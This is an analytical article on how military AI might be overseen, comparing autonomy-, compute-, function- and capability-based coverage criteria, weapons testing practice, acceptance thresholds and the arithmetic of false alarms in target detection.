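# Performance thresholds and stress tests in the oversight of military AI

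## Military AI, oversight and weapons testing

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise takes human perception or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in drone footage, steering an aircraft when satellite navigation fails, or ranking targets for a commander. Some of it is used in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, but much of it is not. Governments, campaigners and researchers disagree about how to oversee these systems, including whether overseers should examine the human's role in the attack, the care taken in design and training, or the system's measured performance.

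In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, argue that AI specialists should help define performance thresholds for military AI and stress-test it. Stress-testing means deliberately putting a system in degraded, unfamiliar or hostile conditions to find where it fails. They do not say what any of the thresholds should be.

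### Fixed rules, trained models and decision support

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds an air-defence radar to crash into. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the weapon flies to an area that its users set before launch and switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions. It may then use pre-programmed rules to rank the radars it finds, and if the preferred target is missing it moves on to a secondary one. Nobody approves the strike. *HARPY* (2025), the sales brochure of its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, whereas the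 HARM, a homing missile for the same kind of target, has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation.

None of this requires machine learning, and the design dates from the 1980s. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat the Harpy as a predictable machine that older regulation already covers. That description fits the mechanism better than the outcome, because whoever launches such a weapon may not know which object it will hit, or when. Bode and Watts (2023) base much of their concern on that uncertainty in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of 24 of these weapons.

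A Ukrainian drone with machine vision can also attack a radar, but it recognises the radar by its appearance rather than by the signal it emits, as the Harpy does. The software identifies the launcher or radar in the video picture, designates it as the target and adjusts the control surfaces for the dive, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). No engineer could write out rules for every angle, season and camouflage net, so developers train a model on examples. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, one Ukrainian training platform has 5 million annotated battlefield frames, and more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use for strikes.

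The ministry adds that a human operator makes the final decision on the target, although the drone can complete its approach after jamming has cut the link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. The older weapon is therefore more autonomous than the newer one, which contains the technology whose failures are harder to foresee. A rule based only on autonomy would rank the older weapon as the greater concern, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about machine learning.

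A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the formal decision. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. Analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same interface. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though presumably many teams worked at once.

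CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a March 2026 promise by US admiral Brad Cooper that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. But the person chooses among objects that a model has marked, and people may never notice a vehicle that the model missed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite evidence that users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure.

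### How a trained model produces a label

A camera frame enters the model as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. The model is usually a neural network, which passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed operation, such as setting negative results to zero. The last layer produces one raw score for every label on the developers' list.

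A standard formula called the softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Suppose a network has three labels, and an image produces a score of 4 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus". The confidence for "tank" is then

e^4 / (e^4 + e^2 + e^1) ≈ 0.84

with about 0.11 for "lorry" and 0.04 for "bus", and the operator's screen shows a tank at 84 per cent. Developers normally choose a cutoff below which the screen shows nothing. A lower cutoff brings up more of the real tanks along with more false alarms.

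Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. A program runs labelled images through the network, compares each output with the label a person supplied, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of images until the errors stop shrinking.

The 84 per cent only compares the scores of the labels on the list, and is not the chance that the object is a tank. To learn whether labels issued at 84 per cent are right 84 times in a hundred, a tester has to check many of them against ground truth, meaning what the objects really were. A network whose only labels are tank, lorry and bus also has no correct label for a combine harvester. The formula will still divide the full 100 per cent among the three, and "tank" may come out far ahead. Designers can add a label for "none of these", which helps, but its reliability also depends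 on examples that somebody thought to collect. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the US Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data. It gives the example of a model that mislabels an object it never encountered in training, and warns of the consequences when such a label informs a targeting decision.

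Reading the program will not reveal these errors in advance. A neural network's code consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add, and the same code can classify tanks or skin complaints depending on the weights. A network may have many millions of weights, none of them written by a person, and a single weight seldom means anything by itself. An engineer can, at least in principle, look up the rule that determines what a rule-based weapon does when two radars are transmitting. To find out what a network does, the engineer has to run it, and the runs cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Researchers are working on methods for interpreting networks' inner workings, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider interpretability too poorly standardised for complex models and would prioritise real-world performance over it.

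### How a conventional weapon is tested

Armed forces tested weapons by their performance long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. Test and evaluation means measuring a weapon's performance according to a plan and judging whether it is good enough. The Air Force version, as the National Academies describe it, begins with requirements. The programme office writes a master plan with thresholds (the least the service will accept), objectives (what it hopes for), evaluation criteria and the points at which officials decide whether to continue.

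Developmental testing comes next and determines whether the weapon meets its technical specification and its contract. Engineers test components and subsystems, then the integrated hardware and software. If the weapon fails, it goes back to design. Otherwise it moves on to operational testing, in which representative personnel try to carry out their mission with it under conditions as close as possible to combat. A weapon that passes this stage is cleared for fielding, while one that fails returns to developmental testing. The service declares an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the weapon effectively. Full capability, which marks the end of testing and development, may follow only years later.

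AI fits that last step badly because the sequence assumes a finished product whose behaviour doesn't change. Developers need to retrain a model as conditions change, and a retrained model can behave differently on any input. The National Academies concluded that testing processes that had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years fail for AI. As of 2023, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test and sustain AI. In the few cases the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, engineers had added AI to a system already in the field, outside the usual acquisition route. The committee wanted the Air Force to detect when a fielded model departs from expected performance, retrain it on the new observations, and evaluate it again under both old and new conditions. This requires weapons that record their own sensor data and a way to send that data back, but forward units in a conflict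 often lack the bandwidth.

### Three views of oversight

Supporters of meaningful human control want people to keep real command over the use of force, and they want binding law to forbid weapons that make this impossible. Their main demands are more selective than the blanket ban that Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute to the humanitarian position. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and would restrict the others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar line. Bode and Watts would also keep machine learning out of the targeting functions of loitering munitions. Campaigners' reasons in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)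 include unlawful killing, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise a measurement problem, which is that nobody has settled what makes control "meaningful" when an attack moves fast or involves many machines at once.

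The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets appropriate human judgement as its standard. Defenders of this standard rely on judgement that people exercise beforehand, when they test the system, train its operators and design it to be robust, rather than on a person controlling each use of force. The practical case is strong where a defence must react faster than a human can, or where a swarm is too large for anyone to supervise each member. Many who hold this view regard military AI as a natural extension of older automation and think present rules suffice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reply that the standard often lacks any metric for sufficient judgement and any method for assessing an opaque model that continues to learn. They also cite critics who fear that vague assurances about design obscure who is responsible, especially when the assurances come from a contractor.

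Advocates of control based on measured behaviour distrust labels such as "autonomous" and "human in the loop" (meaning that a person makes the decision to attack). One weapon can carry both labels. According to SIPRI, the Harop, an upgrade of the Harpy, has one mode in which an operator can abort the attack and another that is fully autonomous. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call instead for task-specific benchmarks, audits of failures, stress tests and monitoring after fielding. These are meant to make the principles of control or judgement testable, not to replace them, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from commanding soldiers. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues similarly that regulators controlling the weaponisation of AI should set thresholds by what systems can do under realistic conditions, not by computing power or model size, and that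 evaluators should be independent of the firms they assess.

Performance thresholds and stress tests both rely on test results to predict how a system will behave in battle. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They conclude that for agentic systems, which plan and act over several steps, test results do not justify general claims about behaviour in the field, though they may support narrower ones, such as claims about a bounded mission. Test results also do not answer the objection that a machine should never select a human target, however seldom it errs.

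### Three kinds of threshold

"Threshold" has several meanings in this debate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use it both for the point at which oversight begins and for the performance a system must reach.

A coverage criterion determines whether a system is subject to oversight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would cover systems that need machine learning to function and that contribute to decisions on lethal force. They call these AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems (AI-LAWS), a slightly misleading name because the category includes software that only advises a human. Maven is covered, as is a drone that recognises its target with a neural network, but the original Harpy is not.

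An acceptance threshold is the level of performance a system must reach before it is fielded. It needs a number, a task and a set of conditions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that its Avengers Labs platform detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment shown in the video streams of a command system. This is a claim about recall, the share of real targets found. It does not include a false positive rate, the share of non-targets wrongly flagged, and it concerns video streams, not the model aboard a drone. The ministry also does not state a pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether 70 per cent is a success.

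A retest trigger is a change that calls earlier test results into question, such as a retrained model, a new camera, a first winter in the field, or a rise in the number of wrong labels that operators report. Rule writers have to settle the coverage criterion, the pass mark and the retest trigger separately. A strict pass mark has no effect on a system that the coverage criterion leaves out, and a pass is weak evidence about a model that engineers have since retrained.

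## Which systems should come under oversight

Policymakers can decide which military AI systems to oversee based on how much the systems do on their own, the resources used to build them, their function, or their test results. Each criterion requires different evidence and covers different weapons and software.

### Degree of autonomy

Most official definitions rely on autonomy. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. To apply these definitions, an assessor therefore has to know who or what chooses the target once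 the weapon is active, but doesn't need to know how the software makes the choice.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers many old systems. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) count anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, although the Pentagon's directive excludes mines in a separate clause. They also point out that the wording isn't limited to machines, so it would cover a combat dog and arguably a soldier. Software that recommends targets doesn't qualify because it fires nothing, but how close it comes depends on what "select" means. In the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, the researcher Heather Roff asks whether the word means choosing a target or merely detecting one. If detection is enough, a model that marks a vehicle on a screen already meets the "select" half of the definition.

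Stricter definitions cover too few systems. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the term "autonomous system" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the wording served a political aim. The ministry has since softened the definition.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues reject "full autonomy" as the threshold for oversight for much the same reason. They cite an influential proposal under which a system would have to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. That threshold would exclude from oversight most systems that armed forces have fielded or soon will. They also object that no single label fits a loitering munition with both human-authorised and autonomous modes, and that a system that advises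 commanders may influence a lethal decision without carrying it out.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon's policy office, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a spectrum and depends on human choices about use as well as on technology. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. A spectrum describes weapons better than a yes-or-no label, but a rule still needs a point on it at which duties begin. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted standard or benchmark for deciding whether a system is a fully autonomous weapon.

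### Computing power and function

The amount of computation used to train a model looks like a more objective criterion. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take over 3,000 years to reach that total, so only very large data centres come near it. Much of the measure's appeal is that a regulator needs only one number from the developer and can check it against chip sales and data-centre records.

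Military targeting seldom needs models large enough to reach a compute threshold. In *The LLM Mirage*, Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie report that Ukraine uses models with millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models (the kind behind chatbots). These run on Nvidia boards with roughly a fourteenth of the power of a leading data-centre chip. They also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training a detector to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A compute threshold misses both the Ukrainian models and a detector trained on Zhousidun, but would cover a giant model with no military use.

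A criterion based on function selects systems for oversight by what they do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes military AI by whether it processes intelligence, nominates targets, guides a weapon in its last seconds, runs a whole engagement, controls a swarm or handles an army's paperwork. To apply the criterion, an assessor has to trace where a system's output goes and who acts on it. The criterion covers software that nominates targets, even though it fires nothing, and excludes payroll software, however sophisticated.

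But a system's function can change while its code stays the same. An object detector can count lorries for an intelligence summary and supply a strike list later the same day. Classifying systems by function alone also puts a neural network in the same class as the Harpy, which follows written rules, and so doesn't help anyone concerned with the failures of machine learning.

### The two criteria for AI-LAWS

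To meet Simmons-Edler and colleagues' machine-learning criterion, a system must use machine-learning or AI methods, such as neural networks, that are "necessary for system function" and pose AI-specific risks. Their examples of these risks are misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, changing in performance over time after deployment (drift), and performing worse in environments unlike the training data.

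Their lethal-force criterion is "involvement in semi- or fully autonomous targeting and force application". To meet it, a system needs a function that depends on AI or machine learning, has "some degree of autonomy", and contributes to "decision making or advising on the use of lethal force". The criterion applies "with or without human oversight". A system must meet both criteria before what they call enhanced oversight begins.

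The criteria are described as behaviour-based, but an assessor can largely apply them without measuring any behaviour. They ask for yes-or-no answers about the weapon's design (whether it needs a neural network) and its use (whether the network contributes to decisions on force). Neither criterion sets a performance threshold, such as an error rate above which oversight begins, so they don't distinguish a model that errs once in ten thousand images from one that errs once in ten. This is defensible, since nobody knows the error rate before testing.

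The clause on AI-specific risks is more awkward. If it is a separate condition, someone has to test a system to decide whether it needs testing, and a developer could argue that its own model doesn't drift. If every system that depends on machine learning poses such risks, the clause adds nothing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave it out of their summary figure and describe systems that meet both criteria as likely to have these failures. They therefore seem to presume the risks rather than require proof of them, which is more workable.

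### Four systems classified

The Harpy runs on written rules, so it fails the machine-learning criterion. It also fails the lethal-force criterion, even though it strikes radars without anyone's approval, because only a capability that requires AI or machine learning counts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" as synonyms, which largely rules out contesting this result with a broader definition of "AI". Under such a definition, a table of rules might count as one of the older AI approaches that, as Horowitz and Kahn note, often underlie the autonomy in existing weapons.

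Definitions based on autonomy rank the Harpy near the top. It is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) places it between the upper tiers of autonomy, because users commonly give it specific objectives before launch but its long loitering time leaves the outcome partly open.

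The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, is a harder case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include it among their examples, but write only that it "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting. If the reports are right, a model that recognises a howitzer and steers the drone into it clearly contributes to a lethal decision. Whether machine learning is necessary for the system to function depends on what counts as the system. If an operator can also watch the video and fly the drone into the howitzer by hand, the drone works without the model, but its automatic recognition does not.

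The criteria serve their purpose better if the word "necessary" is applied to each capability separately rather than to the whole drone, which would exclude the Lancet and almost any other weapon that has a manual mode. The criteria would then cover the Lancet, but an outside assessor would still need to examine the software, perhaps from a captured drone, and a later batch might carry a different version. The Pentagon's categories depend instead on whether a person chose the howitzer as the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* does not class loitering munitions as autonomous when they wait before attacking a target that a person has designated.

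Project Maven meets the machine-learning criterion because its computer-vision models produce the boxes that analysts check, and they can misidentify a vehicle. It meets the lethal-force criterion because those boxes inform decisions to strike. It surely also has "some degree of autonomy", since the models search the video and mark objects without a person directing them to each one, but this criterion is the most open to dispute. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Horowitz and Kahn likewise place decision-support systems at an earlier stage of an operation than weapons, and state that they are not weapon systems. If the words "with or without human oversight" are applied as written, Maven meets the criteria even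 though a person approves the strike.

A logistics planner might forecast how much fuel, how many spare parts and how many shells each unit will need, and then route the lorries. Armed forces use AI for such work, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A planner that learns its forecasts from past consumption may well meet the machine-learning criterion, since it could perform badly in a new climate or a new kind of war. A planner that solves the routing problem with conventional mathematics does not meet that criterion. Neither kind meets the lethal-force criterion if it is used only to move supplies. But if a targeting program uses the forecasts to decide which batteries to offer a commander for a strike, the planner does meet it, because it then affects the choice of weapon and the criteria set no minimum for how large its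 contribution must be.

### Measured capability as the criterion

Gupta and Reddie want legal oversight to depend on what a system can do. *The LLM Mirage* defines AI weaponisation to include the intentional use of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict. The definition also covers systems with an "objective immediate capability" to produce these effects, whatever their developers intended, and systems that materially facilitate them. A small targeting model can therefore qualify even if a large general-purpose model does not. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could find military targets is not covered.

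Benchmarks would provide evidence of capability. Each one specifies a dataset, the performance metrics, the operational context and the hardware. For target recognition, evaluators might degrade a set of overhead images as a damaged or jammed sensor would, then measure recall and precision (the share of flagged objects that are real targets). Other tests could show whether a group of drones completes its task after losing some members. Governments would use the results to set the thresholds for their controls and to update them. If testers found that better algorithms had made a dangerous capability possible on mid-range chips, the US Commerce Department would have to revise its export thresholds at once.

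Gupta and Reddie do not give any scores, and their thresholds mainly concern exports and disclosure. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to know which weapons an army's own testers should examine, and a capability test can give the wrong answer to that question. A model that finds 90 per cent of radars worries an export official because it works. Civilians near the front have more to fear from one that finds 40 per cent and also flags buses, but a benchmark for dangerous capability might exclude that model because of its low score. The definition would still cover it once an army intentionally used it to cause harm, but that coverage would depend on the army's intention and not on the benchmark.

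A capability criterion also takes more work to apply than categorical criteria. Evaluators have to test every plausible candidate to learn which systems the rules cover, whereas an assessor using categorical criteria can often tell from design documents and a description of use.

Applied to the same four systems, the approaches give these results:

| System | Pentagon definition of autonomy | More than 10^26 training operations | AI-LAWS criteria | Weaponisation definition |
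|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Arguably yes | No | No | No, unless written rules count as AI |
| Lancet | Yes, if it can choose its own target | Very unlikely | Yes, if the reports are right | Yes, if the reports are right |
| Project Maven | No, because it is not a weapon | Unlikely for its image models | Yes | Yes |
| Logistics planner | No | Unlikely | No, unless it shapes strike options | Possibly, if it gives an advantage in war |

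The compute threshold would probably miss all four systems. The two newer proposals differ on the logistics planner. Gupta and Reddie's definition is wider here because they expressly include logistics optimisation among the applications that can create an asymmetric advantage.

### Whether the AI-LAWS criteria cover too much

Critics complain that the American definition of lethal autonomous weapons could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The machine-learning criterion excludes most of that older equipment. The lethal-force criterion is broad in a different way, because almost any military software contributes at least indirectly to decisions about using force. For example, a commander may decide to strike because of an intercepted call that a program translated.

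Simmons-Edler and colleagues' examples add to the doubt. They present 26 systems as meeting their criteria, but in the caption they describe systems with "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", and an unmanned vehicle does not necessarily use AI for targeting. They write that the Estonian THeMIS ground vehicle has autonomous navigation and "potentially targeting". If it has only autonomous navigation, it does not meet their criteria.

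How serious this is depends on what oversight involves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose closer scrutiny, not a ban, for systems that meet their criteria. Covering a system needlessly therefore takes up some of testers' time, whereas a targeting model left out may reach a battlefield without any suitable test. This favours a wide boundary up to a point, but testers are scarce, and Gupta and Reddie warn that centralised evaluation can become a bottleneck. A drafter could narrow "contributes" to software whose output identifies a target, ranks it, or proposes an attack on it. This would keep Maven but exclude the translator and, in most of its uses, the logistics planner.

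Lundgren and Wood doubt that one definition can serve every purpose. As a more general remedy, they propose a broad base definition to which drafters add terms for the case at hand, such as whether a weapon targets people or objects. A rule that triggers testing can then cover many more systems than one that prohibits a weapon. They also want the base definition not to prejudge later arguments. The clause on AI-specific risks arguably prejudges them, because it defines systems partly by the danger that the tests are meant to measure.

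### Whether the Pentagon's definitions need only an update

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons to account for rapid changes in AI, AP reported. Just Security, which gives the deadline as 90 days, argues for tightening the definitions rather than starting again. Its main example is the phrase "specific target group". If a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, the tanks may have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The phrase leaves unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and who would answer for an unlawful strike if it did. Clearer wording could settle both questions without a new category.

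Before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons policy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* also said the policy did not need a broad rewrite, but criticized the Pentagon for starting to use the term "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining it.

The existing text is also stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and requires rigorous verification and realistic testing for both. An AI-guided munition therefore needs testing under either label. The autonomous label adds a further review by senior officials, with some exceptions. The directive also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Lawfare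 notes that, contrary to a common misperception, the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it separately excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore does not cover a reconnaissance drone that uses a neural network to find targets for artillery, or Maven, if Horowitz and Kahn are right about decision support. Clarifying the term "specific target group" will not change this. Just Security concedes that it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

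The gap may grow, because the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. Updating the directive would be enough to clarify who chooses the target. But the Pentagon would have to make a larger change, extending the directive to software that is not a weapon, to cover the reliability of the models that inform that choice.

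### Escaping oversight by description

Gubrud (2015) objected to an earlier version of the directive because it exempted semi-autonomous weapons from certification. He argued that any weapon fitting that description could be developed, bought and used, even if it was meant to kill people. The Department of Defense kept much of this arrangement in 2023. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review if its users do not intend it to function autonomously in any mode. Officials must document that judgement before development and again before fielding, which leaves a record of how they intend to use the weapon but not of what it can do, which may be much more.

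Manufacturers can also choose how to describe their systems, and Just Security warns that contractors will often use whatever terms win contracts. Its example is the American company Anduril, whose Altius drones can carry out a whole mission on their own. The company has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. The same drone could therefore fall into any of the Pentagon's three classes, depending on whether the assessor goes by its capability, its marketing or its reported use. The autonomy of the Turkish Kargu-2 is also disputed. A UN report on its use in Libya led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, but its maker denies this and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

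The AI-LAWS criteria rule out the easiest way to avoid oversight, which is to add a person who approves each strike. A developer could still claim that its model is convenient but not necessary. An assessor can check this by switching the model off and repeating the mission. If crews find 80 of 100 hidden vehicles with the model and 30 without it, the claim fails. A developer might instead describe target-finding software as a tool for "situational awareness". To test that description, the assessor needs logs to see how often strike orders began with an object the software had marked. The armed forces hold those logs, so the check depends on their cooperation.

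Relabelling a system does little to help a developer avoid a measured capability criterion, but developers can manipulate the measurement. Gupta and Reddie accept that people can optimise against a benchmark. A firm that wants to stay outside the rules has an incentive to lower its score, whereas the usual worry is that firms will inflate theirs. Such a firm can easily lower its score by raising the model's confidence cutoff, which reduces recall in the test, and the customer can lower the cutoff again after delivery.

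## Setting a performance threshold and showing that a system meets it

Someone has to decide how well a system under oversight must perform before an armed force may use it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would have an international process set thresholds for performance in changed conditions as well as familiar ones. An acceptance threshold has to specify a number, a task and a set of conditions, as well as which errors count, how testers count them, what they compare the result with, and how sure they must be.

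One example of how these choices fit together is a small drone that flies over farmland near the front, uses a neural network to recognise armoured vehicles, and nominates them to an operator as targets. The performance figures below are hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

### From a mission to a pass mark

The drone can miss an armoured vehicle, which may go on to kill soldiers, or nominate the wrong object, which may waste a munition on a wreck or kill the passengers of a bus. A contract that rewards developers for avoiding only one of these errors gives them a reason to tolerate more of the other. The Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contractor is paid only for detecting attacks, it will penalise missed attacks heavily in training, and false alarms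 may rise until troops can no longer use the device. Rewarding both detection and a low false-alarm rate may not solve the problem, because the contract may weight them differently than commanders would.

Generic scores have the same weakness. The F1 score, for example, divides twice the number of correct detections by that same figure plus all the misses and false alarms. It therefore treats a missed tank and a bus wrongly nominated as a target as equally bad. According to the Department of Defense, training a model towards such a balanced score is almost never ideal for operations. The department suggests that developers train several experimental models with different penalties and plot each one's recall against its false positive rate. The curve shows how many more targets the drone would miss for each reduction in false alarms. The right trade-off depends on the mission, so it may not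 be at the bend in the curve, where the compromise often looks best. A brigade facing an armoured attack, for example, may accept more false alarms than a unit patrolling a town could.

Some false alarms are also more serious than others. The drone's model recognises armoured vehicles but doesn't distinguish friendly from enemy ones, so nominating a friendly tank counts as a correct detection even though it would be disastrous for the brigade. A rule writer might tolerate a fair number of nominated wrecks but set far lower limits for friendly vehicles and buses, with a separate test for each.

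The unit of counting matters almost as much as the error. Suppose the drone films a lorry for ten seconds at 25 frames a second, and the model has a 0.04 per cent chance of calling it a tank in any one frame. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over the 250 frames would be 1 − 0.9996^250, or about 9.5 per cent. Successive frames are usually very similar, so the true figure lies somewhere between 0.04 and 9.5 per cent. A developer who reports errors per frame and a commander who thinks in terms of vehicles may therefore have very different ideas of how often the same drone raises a false alarm. Counting each vehicle once per pass is closer to the commander's concern.

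The Air Force's test plans give both a minimum and a desired value. According to the National Academies, developmental and operational testers both check a system against its key performance parameters, so the same requirement has to make sense to engineers and to the unit that will fly the drone. The requirement for this drone might be to find at least 90 per cent of armoured vehicles, and preferably 95 per cent, in daylight over open farmland, counted per vehicle and per pass. A second requirement would limit wrong nominations, and both would state the confidence that the test must provide.

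The Department of Defense notes that developers generally cannot work out the acceptable limits by themselves. It recommends that testers help align a model's specifications with the mission, possibly through simulation. For example, testers could simulate a day's fighting at several false alarm rates to see at which rates operators fall behind or munitions run out. This can show which error rates would make the mission fail, but not how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

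### Human crews, existing weapons and fixed standards

Many proposals would require AI to perform at least as well as the people or equipment it would replace. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card for British defence teams made in collaboration with the government laboratory Dstl, applies this rule whenever AI replaces people or established methods. It adds that combat may demand a much higher standard than training. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also recommends using the proficiency standards of human operators as a baseline, but acknowledges that suitable standards may not exist, some need expert interpretation, and they may fit new capabilities badly.

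In a fair comparison, the crew and the model get the same video, weather and time limit, as they do in some exercises. The choice of crew can also decide the result, because the drone may look poor against an elite crew and excellent against tired novices. When testers assess how well users have been trained, the Department of Defense wants them to observe representative personnel rather than engineers, contractors or specially selected "golden" crews, and the same advice makes sense here.

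A less obvious comparator is an existing weapon. The drone and its operator should be compared with an artillery gun and its observer, including the time each takes and the people each puts at risk. The observer must be included because he or she chooses where the shell lands. Any detector is better at recognition than the shell alone, which can't distinguish a tank from a bus.

Some safety engineers prefer a fixed standard. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They argue that safety concerns the harm a system causes while pursuing its purpose, not how well it achieves that purpose, and that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failure. A crew might mistake a lorry for a tank in fog at three kilometres,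 whereas a neural network might do so at 300 metres in sunshine because of a shadow. Every drone that carries the same model might then repeat the mistake.

This objection shows that matching the human average is not enough, but the average still matters, because a detector that misidentifies more vehicles than the crew it replaces would need a strong justification. The British wording, "at a minimum", allows a stricter limit on particular errors, which a fixed standard can supply. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of safety integrity levels, which classify how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. Level 1 permits failure on 1 to 10 per cent of those occasions, and level 4 on only 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Applying these levels to the drone would require deciding what counts as an occasion, such as every lorry the drone sees or every nomination the operator approves.

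### Why rare targets produce many false alarms

Suppose the drone scans 1,000 objects in a day, of which 20 are armoured vehicles. With a recall of 95 per cent, it nominates 19 of the 20. A false positive rate of 5 per cent produces 49 wrong nominations because it applies to the other 980 objects. The operator receives 68 nominations, of which 19 are right, so the precision is 28 per cent.

The drone classified 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent, but a program that never nominated anything would score 98 per cent.

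The general relation is

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, the share of all objects that are targets. With recall and the false positive rate held at 95 and 5 per cent, precision depends entirely on how common the targets are:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
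| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 49.9 | 4% |

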